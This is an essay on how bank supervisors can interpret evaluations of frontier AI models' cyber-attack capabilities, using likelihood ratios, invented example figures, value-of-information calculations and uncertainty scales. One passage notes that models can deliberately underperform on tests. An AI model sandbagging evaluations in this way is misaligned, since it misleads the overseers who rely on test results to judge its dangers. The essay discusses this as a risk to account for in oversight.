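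In much of the world, supervisors will mostly be reviewing developers' self-assessments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI, of which 90 provided for self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party. Independent checks were most common in financial supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, expects financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. But most of the jurisdictions had not addressed what passing a test would mean, which for a supervisor depends on the decision the test is supposed to inform.

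### An example with invented figures

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a new model can take over a typical company network, and at first thinks the probability is 20%. All figures in this example are invented.

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the model has the ability, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model does not.

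The developer announces that the model can take over such networks. The supervisor thinks the developer would announce this 80% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false, since the claim attracts customers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which doubles the odds to 0.5 and raises the probability to 33%.

Then a tester with its own access runs the model on a simulated network, and the model takes over the network. A model with the ability would pass this test only 30% of the time, because the tester has few attempts and little time to improve the prompts. A model without the ability would pass 5% of the time, because the simulated network might be unusually easy. Dividing 30% by 5% gives a likelihood ratio of 6.

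| What the supervisor knows | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet about this model | 0.25 | 20% |
| The developer's claim | 0.5 | 33% |
| The claim, and a tester who relays the developer's data | 0.5 | 33% |
| The claim, and a successful independent test | 3 | 75% |

A supervisor that mistook the relayed data for an independent test would go from 33% to 75% without having learned anything.

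Many real testers fall in between. If a tester runs the model itself but uses the developer's tasks and harness, the supervisor might give the result half its weight by taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. This gives a ratio of about 2.4 and a probability of 55%.

A likelihood ratio also shows when no evidence could change a conclusion. Before the Iraq war, most American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. When Iraq said, truthfully, that the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story. A supervisor would make the same mistake if it took a high score as proof that a model is dangerous and a low score as proof that the model is hiding its ability. Models can underperform deliberately, but the supervisor has to decide beforehand how likely that is, and then treat a low score as some evidence that the model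 is not dangerous.

Suppose the supervisor can require banks to take a protective measure that would cost each bank €10 million. If the model has the ability, the measure would avert an expected loss of €40 million per bank, which already accounts for the chance that nobody attacks. The measure is worth taking if the probability that the model has the ability is above 10/40, or 25%.

The supervisor already put the probability at 33% after the developer's claim, so it should require the measure without waiting for the test, because neither result would change the decision. A success would raise the probability to 75%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and would lower it to 27%, which is still above 25%.

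For a measure that costs €24 million and averts the same loss, the threshold is 24/40, or 60%. The developer's claim alone does not justify the measure, but a successful independent test does. If the tester deserves only half weight, the probability is 55%, which is below the threshold, and the measure is not worth taking. The supervisor then has to look closely at how independent the tester was.

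### When access is worth fighting for

The value of a test is the amount by which it improves decisions on average. The model has a 13% chance of passing the independent test. If it passes, the expected gain from the €24 million measure is 0.75 × 40 − 24, or €6 million. Before it is run, the test is therefore worth 0.13 × 6, or about €0.8 million, to each bank considering that measure. It is worth nothing to a bank considering the €10 million measure.

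A more thorough test would be more useful. Suppose a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time and a model without it 15% of the time. A pass would still have a likelihood ratio of 6, but a failure would now lower the probability from 33% to about 6%, and the supervisor could spare banks the cheaper measure too.

| Test | Value per bank, €10 million measure | Value per bank, €24 million measure |
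|---|---|---|
| Brief (30% and 5%) | €0 | €0.8 million |
| Thorough (90% and 15%) | €4.7 million | €2.4 million |
| Never wrong | €6.7 million | €5.3 million |

Brief access can confirm that a model is dangerous, but a failure to find danger is informative only if the access was long and deep. A few days of testing on the developer's terms will therefore rarely justify telling banks to do less. A supervisor that hopes to relax its demands should insist on more time, safeguards switched off, and help getting the model to perform at its best.

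Doctors face the same choice when they consider ordering a test. Pauker and Kassirer's rule, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, is to treat without testing if the disease is likely enough, do neither if it is unlikely enough, and test only in between. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the usual form of this rule undervalues tests, because it assumes a fixed line between positive and negative when many tests give a graded result. Cyber ranges also give graded results, such as a model completing at most 30 of the 32 steps in an attack. That may be enough evidence for a supervisor to take a measure that imposes little burden, but a supervisor considering a more burdensome one may want to see a complete attack.

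Much of what the ECB asked of banks in July, such as listing their software and testing their backups, was cheap compared with the losses it could prevent, so the ECB would probably have asked for it whatever a test of Mythos had found. The case for access to the model is stronger when the measure is expensive. HSBC's pause on all but mandatory system changes may be an example, and a supervisor that wanted every bank to do the same would need good evidence about the attacker.

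One test can inform decisions at many banks. If 100 banks faced the choice over the €24 million measure, even the brief test would be worth €80 million. Running an attack on a cyber range costs very little by comparison, although the staff and the negotiations cost more. But access is worth much less if AISI will publish the same result next week, and nothing for a decision that the supervisor has already had to make.

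### Are the numbers false precision?

Nobody knows whether the starting probability is 20% or 10%, or whether the developer's claim deserves a ratio of 2, so exact figures can make a guess look like a measurement. British intelligence analysts avoid exact figures because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) instead sets out standard phrases, each tied to a probability range. "Likely", for example, means roughly 55% to 75%.

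But the same phrase can cover probabilities that call for different decisions. In the example, 55% and 75% are both "likely", yet only 75% justifies the €24 million measure. The American scale has the same problem, since its "likely" runs from 55% to 80%.

There is also evidence that rounding makes forecasts worse. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues replaced the numbers in 888,328 forecasts of world events with broader categories like those that intelligence agencies use, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the paper, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that although false precision can be a real concern, coarse scales discard the most information from the best forecasters.

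This is only a partial answer for bank supervisors. Those forecasters answered many questions and could later check whether they were right. A supervisor makes few estimates about frontier models and may never learn whether a model could have broken into a particular bank. The supervisor's estimates are therefore probably much less accurate than the forecasters' were.

The better reply is that the supervisor has to decide anyway. If it requires the €24 million measure, it is acting as though the probability were above 60%, whether or not it writes a number down. Writing the numbers down lets other people challenge them and shows how wrong they can be before the decision changes. Once the supervisor has taken the developer's claim into account, the independent test needs a likelihood ratio of only 3 to justify the €24 million measure, so the decision is the same whether the true ratio is 4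 or 8. If the ratios for the claim and the test are both right, any starting probability above 11% leads to the same decision.

The supervisor should also report how well supported the estimate is, which the British guidance treats separately from the probability. An estimate of 33% based on one developer's announcement should change a lot after a good test, but if several independent tests already support that estimate, another test should change it much less and would be worth less.

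When even rough probabilities are in dispute, which decision theorists call deep uncertainty, some of them recommend choosing the option whose worst mistake costs least. Requiring the €10 million measure needlessly wastes €10 million, while wrongly leaving it out forfeits €30 million, so an overseer following this rule would require it. For the €24 million measure, the corresponding mistakes cost €24 million and €16 million, so the overseer would reject it. The overseer would still reject it after a successful independent test, because the rule doesn't take evidence into account. In a choice like this one, following the rule amounts to assuming a 50% probability that the measure is needed.

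Ranges are usually a better compromise. *Decision‐Making with Heterogeneous Sources of Information* ranks sources by how far anyone can validate them, and combines ranges with an analysis of the value of further information. In the example, the supervisor might put the starting probability between 10% and 30%, the developer's ratio between 1 and 3, and the independent test's ratio between 3 and 10. The final probability is then between 25% and 93%. The €10 million measure breaks even at the bottom of that range, so the supervisor can require it at once. The range does not settle whether to require the €24 million measure. The supervisor could ask banks to begin with their most exposed systems, and could also look for a second tester who does not depend on the first.
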